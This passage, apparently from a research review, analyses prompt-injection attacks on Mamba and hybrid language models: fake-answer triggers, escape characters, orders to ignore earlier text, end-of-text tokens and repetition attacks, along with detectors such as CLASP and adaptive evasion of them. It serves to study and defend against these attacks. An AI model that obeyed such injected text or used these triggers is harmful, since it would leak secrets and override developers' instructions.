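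The newest version of the paper, from September 2026, adds a much stronger transformer, SmolLM3-3B, which is about the same size but has had instruction tuning. It scored 1.000 without a trigger and never fell below 0.983 with one, so these triggers do not defeat a capable transformer. But SmolLM3 differs from Mamba in its data and training as well as its architecture, and a model that can easily answer the questions can be disrupted somewhat and still answer correctly. Jamba, a hybrid made mostly of Mamba layers, also scored close to 1 under the plain-language triggers, though its attention layers or its instruction tuning could explain that.

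The comparison lacks an instruction-tuned pure Mamba model that scores near 1 on ordinary prompts. If fake answers lowered such a model's score to 0.2, the state would be the most likely cause. Without that result, the evidence that the weakness is specific to Mamba is mainly theoretical.

### The warning, the reminder and what Mamba lost

The warning at the start helped Mamba little. Without a trigger, it lowered the score from 0.242 to 0.192. Under attack, it raised the average from 0.091 to 0.120, which is only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Scores rose for all five fake answers and fell for the other two triggers. When the prompt already had the reminder, adding the warning lowered the average under attack from 0.165 to 0.119. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning makes performance worse, perhaps because it adds text to process. Their results support this except where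 the warning is the only defence against a fake answer.

The reminder worked better than the warning. It raised the score under every trigger and increased average accuracy under attack from 54.5% to 58.3%. Recency bias predicts this result because the reminder came later, but the two instructions also differed in wording. The reminder named the abstract in question, while the warning gave a general rule about hostile text. A fairer test of position would use the same sentence in each place and an instruction-tuned model, because a base model may treat a warning as just more text to continue.

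Accuracy recovers after a reminder, which casts doubt on the claim that the triggers irreversibly overwrite the state. A reminder can't restore information that the state no longer contains, so at least some of the information probably survived the trigger and the model had failed to use it.

Confusion could also produce a low score. Because each abstract has one true and one false question, a model that always answers "False" gets half of them right and scores 0, even if its state contains the whole abstract. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that Mamba kept giving valid answers, which they take as a sign that retrieval had failed. But the answers would also be valid if the trigger had only pushed the model towards one of them.

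A further experiment supports the idea that something other than the instruction to forget is responsible. The researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose and refine triggers for Mamba. Gemini tried 146 triggers, and the researchers discarded 38 because of the scoring fault. The most effective remaining trigger, a fake answer stating that the earlier content was gone, lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 51.7%. A matching text stating that the content had been kept still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The fake-answer format therefore seems to cause most of the drop, whatever the answer says. A one-word greeting in the same position had almost no effect.

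This may happen because an answer in ordinary text often marks the end of an exercise, and the next question may be about something else. Training on such text could teach Mamba to take large steps after an answer and clear its state for the next item. This would be real overwriting, triggered by a learned response to the format. Alternatively, Mamba could keep the abstract in its state but treat it as irrelevant, as a transformer could. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by measuring how well a simple classifier recovers the abstract's content from the state before and after the trigger.

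Erasing the whole system prompt might leave the garden-tool shop's assistant free to discuss football, but it would remove the discount code along with the rule to keep it secret. For a leak to happen, the model would have to lose the rule but keep the code. RoBench-25 measures whether a model can still answer questions about facts, so it does not show how often this would happen.

### Mamba-2

Mamba-2 divides each layer's state into heads, which work in parallel, and fades all the numbers in a head by the same factor. The proof still applies, and one large step can clear a whole head, whereas in Mamba some numbers may fade more slowly than others. But the attacker needs tokens that cause large steps in many heads at the same time.

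The seven original triggers, which were supposed to attack the memory, had mixed effects on Mamba-2-2.7b in prompts with only the reminder. Without a trigger, the model scored 0.117, or 55.9% accuracy. Three triggers lowered the score to between 0.058 and 0.075, while three others raised it. The fake system notice raised it to 0.267, a gain of more than 7 points in accuracy. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that these results do not confirm the theory.

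They then ran the same kind of guided search as for Mamba. Of the 95 triggers tested, 37 reduced Mamba-2's score to 0, and all 37 were fake answers. They describe this as total collapse. The effect is real, because far fewer triggers would bring accuracy down to the guessing level by luck alone, but the model was only about 6 points above that level to begin with. Keeping the lowest of many noisy results also exaggerates the damage, so testing the most damaging triggers on new questions would give a fairer estimate. As with Mamba, harmless content in the same format also lowered the score. A fake answer of one meaningless word cut it to 0.075.

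### A signal inside the model

If triggers disturb Mamba in a recognizable way, a defender could look for the disturbance directly. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the length of each block's output vector at the token right after the trigger. In blocks 28 to 37 of Mamba-2.8b, the vectors were longer after every trigger than without one. In block 29, the length rose from 9.49 to between 9.80 and 12.06. They report that longer vectors went with lower RoBench-25 scores, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in all ten blocks and −0.97 in block 29, where −1 would mean that the score fell in a straight line as the length grew.

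Those correlations look much weaker after the scoring correction. The fake system notice produced the largest output in block 29, which fitted the pattern when the notice scored zero, but its corrected score is about the same as with no trigger. The correlation between the corrected scores and the published output sizes is about −0.10 with the reminder and −0.16 with neither defence. The published correlations of −0.9 or stronger appear to predate the correction.

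Without the fake notice, the correlation is −0.94 with the reminder and −0.66 with neither defence. The remaining triggers may therefore still follow the pattern, but there are only seven data points, including the one with no trigger. The fake notice shows that a block can react strongly to a text without the model losing accuracy. The notice's capital letters and exclamation marks are unusual, and output size may partly reflect that.

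### CLASP

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built CLASP, a detector based on the same kind of signal. It reads a document with Mamba-2.8b and flags suspicious text before another model sees it. For each token, CLASP takes up to 409 measurements from 26 of Mamba's blocks. Some are individual numbers in a block's output that tend to be high during an attack, and others describe the whole output, such as its average and size. A set of decision trees then estimates the probability that the token belongs to an attack, and CLASP flags the document if that probability is high enough for any token.

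CLASP was trained and tested on résumés, a natural setting because applicants have a reason to manipulate an automated screener. Each of the 2,483 résumés had three versions: one unchanged, one with one or two attack triggers inserted, and one with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places. The harmless sentences were meant to keep CLASP from learning to treat any inserted text as an attack.

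The table shows results for whole documents, using the 200 most useful measurements. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Test | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triggers as in training, new résumés | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| Hardest unseen family of triggers | 82.2% | 82.6% | about 9% |

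Of the three unseen families, the hardest contained special tokens and texts framed as redaction or safety notices. F1 was 94.3% and 98.3% on the other two. When the researchers held out one trigger at a time and left similar ones in the training data, F1 averaged 96.9%.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 résumés contain a trigger. With familiar triggers, CLASP would catch about 99 and wrongly flag about 40 honest applicants. With the hardest family of unseen triggers, it would catch 83 and wrongly flag around 900. Le Mercier and colleagues found that semicolons, dashes and the word "I" caused many of the worst false alarms, and they recommend that a person review every flag. They also chose each alarm threshold using the test data, so the results for unseen triggers may be optimistic. A company facing a new attack would have to set the threshold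 without examples of it.

CLASP may be detecting the wording of attacks more than damage to the state. It separates its attack set from its harmless set well, but the attack set includes the fake system notice, which barely affects Mamba once the answers are scored correctly, and the harmless set includes the text claiming that earlier content had been kept, which lowers Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points. A detector of hostile wording would still be useful, but an attacker could avoid it by choosing different words. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test CLASP against attackers who know about it and try to evade it, or on documents other than résumés.

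### The contraction-constrained detector

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, October 2026) uses a small state-space model to detect harmful requests, and uses the shrinking of the model's state to make the detector more secure. If the state shrinks at every step, the effects of small changes to the input can't build up without limit, so one can sometimes prove that no small change would alter the detector's verdict.

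The proof covers a simple linear classifier with the update h_t = A h_(t-1) + B u_t, where A and B are the same for every token. The attacker can shift each number in each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token) by at most δ. If r_t is the largest resulting uncertainty in any part of the state, then

r_t ≤ ‖A‖ r_(t-1) + δ‖B‖

Here ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ is the same for B. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the uncertainty never exceeds δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖), however long the text is. If ‖A‖ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the text. Thapliyal compared a classifier trained with a penalty that kept ‖A‖ at 0.999 with one trained without the penalty, in which ‖A‖ reached 1.091. Over 64 tokens, the bound on the uncertainty is about 62 times δ‖B‖ with the penalty and about 2,900 times δ‖B‖ without it.

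The classifiers had to recognize toxic comments. With δ at 0.0001, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments for which the proof guaranteed the verdict from 41% to 59%. With δ at 0.001, it raised that share from 0.3% to 26%.

The guarantee does not cover the jailbreak detector, which has extra components that the proof can't handle. The detector is a two-layer model of about 54,000 parameters that uses Mamba-130M's token embeddings but doesn't run the rest of Mamba, so it can't detect whether a text has disturbed Mamba's state. It caught 517 of 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 395 of 400 in HarmBench, two standard collections. A much simpler classifier, which averages the embeddings and ignores word order, separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly in all three collections in the study, so the recurrent state added nothing to detection.

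Attackers who adapted to the detector nearly always beat it. When Thapliyal let an attacker see only the detector's score and replace words to lower it, 93% of attacks succeeded. An attacker with full access to the detector succeeded every time. In a separate test that allowed only small shifts in the embeddings, the detector caught all 20 harmful requests. But replacing a word can move an embedding much further than that test allowed, so the result is weak evidence that the detector can resist an attacker who rewrites the text.

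## Prompt injection in the hybrid models Jamba and Nemotron

A hybrid model keeps a copy of the system prompt in the KV cache of its attention layers, whereas a pure Mamba model has no other copy if its state loses the prompt. Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether this extra copy protects two hybrids, Jamba-1.7-Mini and Nemotron-3-Nano. The plain-language attacks that weakened Mamba hardly affected Jamba's memory for facts, and only one of them lowered Nemotron's score. However, injected instructions succeeded more often against Jamba than against two Llama transformers. The researchers attribute this to Jamba's recurrent layers, but differences in training could also explain it.

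### What attention layers restore

Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and combines 6 attention layers with 23 Mamba-2 layers. Its ratio of attention layers to Mamba layers is almost twice Jamba's.

Suppose the garden-tool shop's discount code is at token 50 and an attack arrives at token 3,000. Later tokens cannot change what the attention layers stored for token 50, so the model can still look up the code even if the attack clears the recurrent state. In principle one attention layer is enough, since its cache covers the whole text.

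This recovery can still fail. An attention layer computes its query from activations that have passed through the recurrent layers below it, so a disturbed state can produce a poor query. The attack's tokens also have keys, which take attention weight away from the code's key.

The two kinds of layer may also do different jobs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), a theoretical paper, assigns accurate lookup to attention and tracking a changing situation to recurrence. When Afendulev and colleagues separated the two memories in other hybrids, facts came from the KV cache, while an instruction about which language to use depended on the recurrent state. An attack on the recurrent state might therefore leave the discount code intact but damage the rule that protects it, and a test of fact retrieval would not detect the damage.

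### Retrieval after an attack

Jamba scored between 0.992 and 1.000 on RoBench-25 under all seven plain-language triggers, with or without the warning and the reminder. On this scale, 0 means guessing, 1 means a perfect result, and 0.992 means one wrong answer out of 240.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested Nemotron only with the reminder, and restricted its output to "True" or "False" so that it could not reason first. It scored 0.892 without a trigger, making 13 errors, and between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven triggers. It made no errors with two of those six, so something other than memory loss must affect its score.

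The seventh trigger, the fake system notice, lowered Nemotron's score to 0.683, which corresponds to 38 wrong answers. The drop is too large to be chance, but under the same trigger, faulty scoring code cut the first letter off answers from Mamba and three transformers, so the fault does not depend on architecture. It can't have affected all of Nemotron's answers, because the score would then be zero, but Le Mercier and colleagues do not report whether it affected some of them. If the score is accurate, Nemotron still got 84% of the questions right. Its higher proportion of attention layers gave it no visible advantage over Jamba.

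One other trigger reduced Jamba's score to zero. It came from an automated search against Mamba and contains a special token that marks the end of a text. The base transformer Pythia also scored zero with this trigger, although Le Mercier and colleagues present the result as a collapse that pure transformers avoid. Pythia's score had little room to fall, since the model was close to guessing even without a trigger. But the special token on its own did not lower the scores of two other models with recurrent layers. Nemotron scored 0.958 and Mamba-2 scored 0.150, both slightly above their results without it.

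Jamba's zero is not usable evidence about recurrence. An end-of-text marker can lead any kind of model to treat the preceding text as finished, and the same characters can be a special token in one model and ordinary text in another. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this trigger probably exploits a broader weakness than the overwriting of a recurrent state. Faulty scoring code also produced a false zero for Mamba when the special token was the whole trigger, and it is unclear whether Jamba's zero has the same cause.

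In their paper on CLASP, which detects such triggers, Le Mercier and colleagues recommend using it with hybrids such as Jamba and Nemotron. Plain-language triggers hardly affect Jamba's retrieval, so the case for screening its input depends on whether the triggers make injected instructions more likely to succeed.

### The Open-Prompt-Injection comparison

To test that, the researchers used Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Each case pairs a developer's task with an attacker's task. For example, the developer might ask whether a customer's review is positive, while the review contains an instruction to judge whether some other text is spam. The attacker controls only the material the model processes, so the benchmark does not test a user who argues with the system prompt.

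The full benchmark has seven tasks, and *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses a version with 4,900 attack cases. To save computation, Le Mercier and colleagues kept three tasks: judging sentiment, detecting spam and recognizing duplicate sentences. They expected the results to generalize because Liu and colleagues had found similar trends across all seven.

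The benchmark's measure is the attack success value (ASV), which is the model's average score on the attacker's task:

ASV = (1/N) Σ_i M(o_i, r_i)

Here o_i is the model's output in case i, and r_i is the correct answer to the attacker's task. For classification, M is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the attacker's instruction but classifies spam correctly only 70% of the time has an ASV of 0.70, the same as a model that follows the instruction 70% of the time and always classifies correctly.

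Researchers can separate how readily a model follows injected instructions from how well it can carry them out by also measuring its performance on the attacker's task when there is no attack, as in *PromptLocate* (2025). For classification tasks, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful if the output contains either possible answer to the attacker's task, right or wrong.

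The table gives the average ASV for each attack, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations probably show how much ASV varied between pairs of tasks.

| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare injected instruction | 0.490 (0.117) | 0.403 (0.117) | 0.272 (0.179) |
| Preceded by escape characters, such as line breaks | 0.565 (0.089) | 0.467 (0.113) | 0.388 (0.169) |
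| Preceded by an order to ignore earlier text | 0.612 (0.122) | 0.498 (0.062) | 0.142 (0.154) |
| Preceded by a fake answer | 0.713 (0.160) | 0.380 (0.096) | 0.398 (0.142) |
| All three combined | 0.743 (0.165) | 0.510 (0.073) | 0.165 (0.174) |

ASV was higher under the combined attack than under the bare instruction for Jamba (by 0.253) and the smaller Llama (by 0.107), but lower for the larger Llama (by 0.107). Le Mercier and colleagues treat this change as the effect of state-overwriting text on prompt injection, and conclude that Jamba's recurrent layers make it more vulnerable.

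### Does recurrence explain the difference?

The fake answers are the best evidence for that conclusion. They did the most damage to pure Mamba, and used alone they raised Jamba's ASV by 0.223 while slightly lowering the smaller Llama's. Jamba's near-perfect retrieval doesn't rule out damage to its recurrent state, because attention could have preserved the facts while the recurrent layers lost the developer's task.

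The larger Llama has no recurrent state, yet fake answers raised its ASV from 0.272 to 0.398, the same 46% relative increase as Jamba's. Escape characters alone helped the attacker more against this Llama than against Jamba. The larger Llama resisted the combined attack because of one component, the order to ignore earlier text, which lowered its ASV when used alone. Le Mercier and colleagues note this and suggest that the order undermines the injection in a strongly aligned model. If so, the contrast with Jamba partly reflects how each developer trained its model to react to suspicious wording.

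Under the combined attack, the gap between the two Llama transformers is 0.345, larger than the 0.233 gap between Jamba and the smaller Llama, the closer of the two. Something other than architecture produced the larger gap, and the three models had different training, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to architecture. Jamba was also the easiest to attack with the bare instruction, which has no added text meant to overwrite its state. The comparison doesn't measure how well each model does the attacker's tasks without an attack, so some of Jamba's higher ASV could reflect skill at those tasks.

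Jamba's pattern would not be unusual in a transformer. Liu and colleagues found that the combined attack was the most successful overall, and with GPT-4 it beat the other attacks on almost every pair of tasks. It generally worked better on larger models, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The larger Llama reverses that trend, which suggests later training can change the result greatly.

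Results from a public contest also suggest that training affects robustness. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general capability. The contest was not designed to compare architectures, but it shows that robustness can vary widely between models for other reasons.

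### What a controlled test would vary

A controlled test would need models that differ only in how many recurrent layers they have in place of attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes close. It replaces most of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet, then removes two heads from each recurrent layer to match Olmo 3's size and training speed. The finished models still differ in their data mix and learning rate, but the paper also reports controlled comparisons of the architectures.

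Researchers could give such base models the same instruction tuning and feedback training, including examples of injection. They would vary the share of recurrent layers from none to all, and train each version several times to measure chance differences. Each injected instruction would appear alone, after a fake answer, and after harmless text of the same length. The harmless text would show whether added distance alone weakens the developer's instruction. For the garden-tool shop, researchers should score the discount code and the secrecy rule separately.

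Researchers could also exchange memories, as Afendulev and colleagues did. After an attack, they would replace the recurrent state with one from the same prompt without the attack and leave the KV cache unchanged. If the model returned to the developer's task, the recurrent state would have caused the failure. If it still obeyed the attacker, attention to the injected text would be the likelier cause.

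A cheaper experiment could estimate how much of a single hybrid's resistance to prompt injection comes from its post-training. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA released the base model, the final model, and the training recipe and data. Researchers could run the same attacks on both models and on a version retrained without the safety examples. This would not isolate the effect of recurrence.

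### Training and added defences against injection

NVIDIA has trained later Nemotron models specifically to resist prompt injection. For Nemotron 3 Super, it used small classifiers to detect risks in training prompts, including embedded adversarial instructions, and chose the model's intended response based on what they detected. The training examples include brief reasoning about why a request may be unsafe.

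For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained a separate teacher model to resist injection and used it as one of several teachers for the final model. In each training exercise, a user makes a harmless request that requires reading a document, such as a résumé or a support ticket. The document contains a hidden instruction to use a different, sensitive tool. Any call to that tool shows that the attack worked, so no one has to interpret the model's answer. The exercises cover unauthorized actions, data changes, denial of service and data theft. NVIDIA kept only attacks that had already worked on another model.

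Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoSafeHarness* that training of this kind makes a model more likely to obey its rules but can't guarantee it. They tested models as agents, which act through software tools. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful, such as a transfer above an approved limit. In an indirect attack, the instruction is hidden in material that the agent reads, as in NVIDIA's exercises. Without added defences, direct attacks succeeded 50.9% of the time and indirect attacks 40.4%, averaged over fifteen combinations of model and type of work.

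These averages pool different models, so they can't show whether hybrids resist injection better or worse than transformers. The direct attacks also mix attempts to break deployment rules with requests that a model should refuse from anyone, so they are an imprecise measure of how well a system prompt resists injection.

Li and colleagues then added written policies and program checks around the models, with a separate version for each combination. The average attack success rate fell to 12.6% for direct attacks and 7.4% for indirect ones, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 percentage points. Some of these checks can block a tool call after the model has generated it, so they can work even when the model has lost the developer's rule or does not follow it.

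## Mamba and transformers compared on matched training data

Jamba and the two Llama models differ in training as well as architecture, so recurrence may not explain why Jamba was easier to attack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing attacks on two models trained on the same text. An instruction hidden in a translation task worked about as often on Mamba-2.8b (43% of the time) as on the transformer Pythia-2.8b (42%). The clearest difference was in a test of endless repetition, where the transformer did worse. Both models are base models, so neither was trained to follow a system prompt.

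The first version of the study, from October 2025, compared nine models. The 2026 version, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares only these two and focuses on the statistics.

### Nine models in three groups

| Training data | Model | Architecture | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mamba-2.8b | Mamba | 64 |
| The Pile | Mamba-2-2.7b | Mamba-2 | 64 |
| The Pile | Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 32 |
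| The Pile | Transformer++ 2.7b | Transformer with newer components | 32 |
| The Pile | Mamba2attn-2.7b | Hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention | 64 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 64 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon-7B | Transformer | 32 |
| Llama data (undisclosed) | Llama-3.2-3B | Transformer | 28 |
| Llama data (undisclosed) | Llamba-3B | Mamba-2, distilled from a transformer | 28 |

The five Pile models have nearly the same number of parameters, use the same tokenizer and were trained on 300 billion tokens. Two are ordinary transformers, so comparing those two can also show how much transformers differ from each other when trained on the same data.

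The Falcon models are less well matched than the table suggests. The study lists 5 trillion training tokens for the pair, but TII's model card, *falcon 7b*, gives 1.5 trillion for the transformer. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.8 trillion for the Mamba model, almost four times as many. The Mamba model's data also included code, mathematics and, in the last stage of training, a small share of instruction examples.

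The two models may also differ in how much French they know, which matters in a test that asks for French translations. Zuo and colleagues excluded multilingual data from the Mamba model's training data. A machine-written summary on Microsoft's catalogue page *tiiuae falcon 7b* describes the transformer's training data as English and French.

The Llama pair has a different problem, which is that its Mamba model was distilled from its transformer. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) first trained the student's Mamba-2 layers to mix information between tokens as the teacher's attention layers did, and then to reproduce the output of each of the teacher's layers. They copied the teacher's feed-forward layers and token embeddings into the student, then trained the whole student to match the teacher's next-token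 probabilities. This took only 10 billion tokens.

The teacher was first the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and later the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bick and colleagues also used OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, in the final stage. Llewellyn and colleagues, however, compared the student with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from replacing attention or from what the student learned from its instruction-tuned teachers. Learning from them could make the student easier to attack, since a model that has learned to follow instructions, but not whose instructions take priority, may follow an attacker's more readily.

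### The four tests

The tests come from garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Llewellyn and colleagues generated 25 outputs for each of the tests' 222 prompts, or 5,550 per model, at a temperature of 0.75. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero a model always picks the most probable one.

In one test, 58 prompts are meant to make the model output raw terminal codes, the character sequences that make a terminal change colour or show a link. These codes can disrupt a program that displays the output. Another 36 prompts are requests to repeat a word forever, and the attack succeeds if the model starts to output something else. A third set of 64 prompts contains requests for JavaScript code. The attack succeeds if the code uses a package that does not exist in npm, the public package registry, because an attacker could register the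 invented name and publish malicious code under it.

The last 64 prompts are English-to-French translation tasks with an instruction hidden in the passage to translate. Some passages contain an order to disregard the task. Others imitate a finished translation followed by a new user request, much like the fake answers that were most effective against Mamba in the tests by Le Mercier and colleagues.

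Only the translation test gives the model a later instruction that conflicts with an earlier one, so it alone is directly relevant to whether a model keeps following its system prompt. Outputting a terminal code on request breaks no earlier instruction, and neither does inventing a package, which is a factual error.

Even the translation test has no separate system prompt. It puts the task and the hidden instruction in one short prompt, often with only a few dozen tokens between the task and the answer. The test therefore requires little of Mamba's memory and cannot show whether Mamba would still follow a system prompt after a long conversation.

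The scoring can also count a failed attack as a success. It searches the output for the attacker's target phrases, some of which are already in French. A model that faithfully translated the whole passage, including the hidden instruction, would probably reproduce such a phrase, and so would a base model that just copied its prompt.

### Correcting for near-identical prompts

Many prompts in these tests differ by only a word or two. If one works, its near-copies usually will too, so they add little evidence. Llewellyn and colleagues group similar prompts into clusters and weight each cluster equally.

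They first use a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar vectors, and then cluster the prompts by that similarity. They assume that every prompt in cluster k has the same success rate, p_k. Before seeing any results, they treat all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After seeing them,

p_k ~ Beta(1 + successes in k, 1 + failures in k)

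This is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and its mean is (1 + successes)/(2 + attempts). With S clusters, the overall success rate is the plain average

p̄ = (1/S) Σ_k p_k

Suppose the garden-tool shop tries four attacks on its assistant, 25 times each. Three are worded almost identically and succeed every time, while the fourth is quite different and never succeeds. The raw success rate is 75%.

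If the three similar attacks form one cluster, the cluster's rate has a Beta(76, 1) distribution, with a mean of 76/77, or 98.7%. The other attack's rate has a Beta(1, 26) distribution, with a mean of 1/27, or 3.7%. The average of the two rates is about 51%, with a 90% credible interval from about 49% to 55%. The true average lies in that range with 90% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

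Llewellyn and colleagues infer the number of clusters from the results. They start with a broad range of possible numbers, averaging about half the number of prompts, and give more weight to those that explain the results better. For the shop's attacks, two clusters explain the results about 17 times as well as three, and one cluster explains them extremely badly. Two clusters get about 94% of the weight, and the small remaining chance of three or four raises the final estimate to 52%.

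Whether 52% or 75% is the more useful figure depends on what the shop wants to know. The clustered estimate describes how the assistant does across different kinds of attack. If most real attackers use the popular wording, the raw rate is closer to what the shop will see.

Clustering also gives a more accurate estimate of how much evidence a test contains. Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that treating each prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. But the credible intervals still leave out important uncertainty about kinds of attack missing from the test and about how much the success rate would change if someone retrained the same architecture from a different random start.

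### Results for Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b

The table gives attack success rates in percent, with conventional confidence intervals for the raw rates and credible intervals for the clustered rates. Llewellyn and colleagues set the credible intervals at 90% in their plots.

| Test | Mamba, raw | Pythia, raw | Mamba, clustered | Pythia, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal codes | 31 (22–40) | 21 (13–28) | 26 (24–28) | 24 (24–24) |
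| Repetition | 59 (54–65) | 70 (65–75) | 58 (56–60) | 67 (64–69) |
| Hidden instruction | 41 (36–46) | 40 (35–45) | 43 (39–46) | 42 (41–43) |
| Invented packages | 4 (2–6) | 4 (3–6) | 5 (4–5) | 5 (4–5) |

On the terminal codes, Mamba looks 10 percentage points weaker than Pythia in the raw rates, but clustering cuts the gap to 2 points because most of it came from large families of similar prompts. The low rates for invented packages may have little to do with security, because a small base model that rarely writes usable JavaScript has few chances to name a package.

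Mamba and Pythia each followed the hidden instruction and produced the attacker's phrase around 40% of the time, which left room for either to do better or worse. This near-tie is therefore more informative than Le Mercier and colleagues' comparison of the same two models, in which Pythia was close to guessing. If recency bias made Mamba much easier to redirect even within a short prompt, Mamba should have produced the phrase more often than Pythia.

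The gap may still be smaller, depending on how the prompts are clustered. When the researchers used hand-labelled clusters, Mamba's rate was 46% (45–46) and Pythia's was 41% (41–42), a five-point disadvantage for Mamba. When they clustered the same outputs by shared words in the prompts, the rates were 42% (41–43) and 41% (39–43), almost no difference. Mamba's two intervals don't overlap, which is a good reason not to treat these intervals as the full uncertainty.

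Clustering by meaning also helps least on the hidden instruction test. Compared with models that ignore clusters, it reduced the error in predicting Mamba's results by only about 4% on that test, but by up to 73% on the terminal codes. Similar wording is apparently a poor guide to whether a hidden instruction will work on Mamba.

The repetition result is more robust, because Pythia's rate is 9 to 13 points higher than Mamba's under every clustering method and the intervals do not overlap.

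### Why repetition disrupts transformers

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace this failure to transformers' tendency to put a great deal of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. This token, called an attention sink, seems to help the model write fluently by absorbing attention the model does not need elsewhere.

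In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a single neuron in a later layer responds by making that token's internal vector very large. The large vector then attracts attention in the layers above. When a text repeats one word many times, the first attention layer marks later copies as first tokens too. It computes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, so its output after hundreds of copies is nearly the same as its output for the word alone at the start of a text. The later copies then attract far too much attention, and the model stops repeating the word and produces unrelated text.

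Yona and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off the neuron, which greatly reduced the oversized vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also found a targeted correction that stopped the drift without harming the model's general performance. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism in Llama 2, and the team saw similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

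They prove that if a fixed opening text, such as a system prompt, is followed by one word repeated without end, the transformer's representation of the last word approaches its representation of that word alone. The weights in an attention layer add up to one, so the opening text's share shrinks as the repetitions increase. If every token received equal attention, a system prompt of 50 tokens followed by 5,000 repeated ones would get about 1% of the total. A close match between query and key can raise that share, but only up to a limit, so enough repetition will still dilute it.

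A transformer can also lose the influence of early text, even when all of it is still in the KV cache. But the theorem concerns endless copies of one token, and ordinary conversations never come close to that. A filter for repeated words would catch the simplest form of the attack, although Yona and colleagues found that certain sequences of different tokens can disrupt the same mechanism.

Attention sinks may explain why Pythia did worse than Mamba, but Yona and colleagues did not study Pythia. Mamba has no attention layers and still failed 58% of the time, so something else must cause many of the failures. Random sampling could be one cause, since a model that picks the right word with 99% probability at every step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 repetitions. A base model may also treat the request as the start of a document and continue it with different text.

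### Comparing all nine models

In the 2025 comparison, Llewellyn and colleagues found that transformers were generally more robust to the hidden instruction and less likely to invent packages, but more vulnerable on repetition. However, the set contains only four ordinary transformers, and one of them was an exception throughout. The Falcon and Llama pairs also differ in training, as described above. In the best-matched pair with published figures, Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, the transformer has little or no advantage on the hidden instruction.

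The pattern changed when the researchers grouped the models by mathematical ability instead of training data. Comparing models trained on the same data is useful to a developer deciding which architecture to train, but a company choosing between finished models may care more about which of two equally capable ones is harder to attack.

However, matching models by ability can bring back the training differences that matching by data was meant to remove. Zuo and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba before and after its last training stage, which used about a tenth of the tokens and included better data and some instruction examples. With the architecture unchanged, its score rose from 21.8% to 52.5% on a test of school mathematics and from 24.1 to 33.4 on a test of instruction following. Two models with equal mathematics scores may therefore have been trained very differently, which could also affect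 how they respond to a hidden instruction.

Whether two models look well matched also depends on which ability is tested. Bick and colleagues report that Llamba-3B averaged 63.9% over eight benchmarks, slightly above the 61.9% of its first teacher. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 52.7% and the teacher scored 60.4%.

Llewellyn and colleagues also found that distilling a transformer into a Mamba-2 model changed its vulnerabilities. They conclude that the best architecture depends on which attacks a company most needs to resist. That advice is sensible if the differences come from architecture, but the Llama pair is not enough to establish that.

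Most of these models had no instruction tuning, which is the larger gap in the evidence. A 42% success rate for the hidden instruction means that the attacker's phrase was often a plausible continuation, not that the model failed to follow a rule it had been trained to follow.

Nobody appears to have replicated the nine-model comparison, and the 2026 version does not extend it to models trained to prioritize the system prompt. A good first step would be to give the five Pile models the same instruction tuning, then repeat the translation test with the task in a system prompt and a long conversation before the attack.

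## Jailbreak rates in safety-trained models of four architectures

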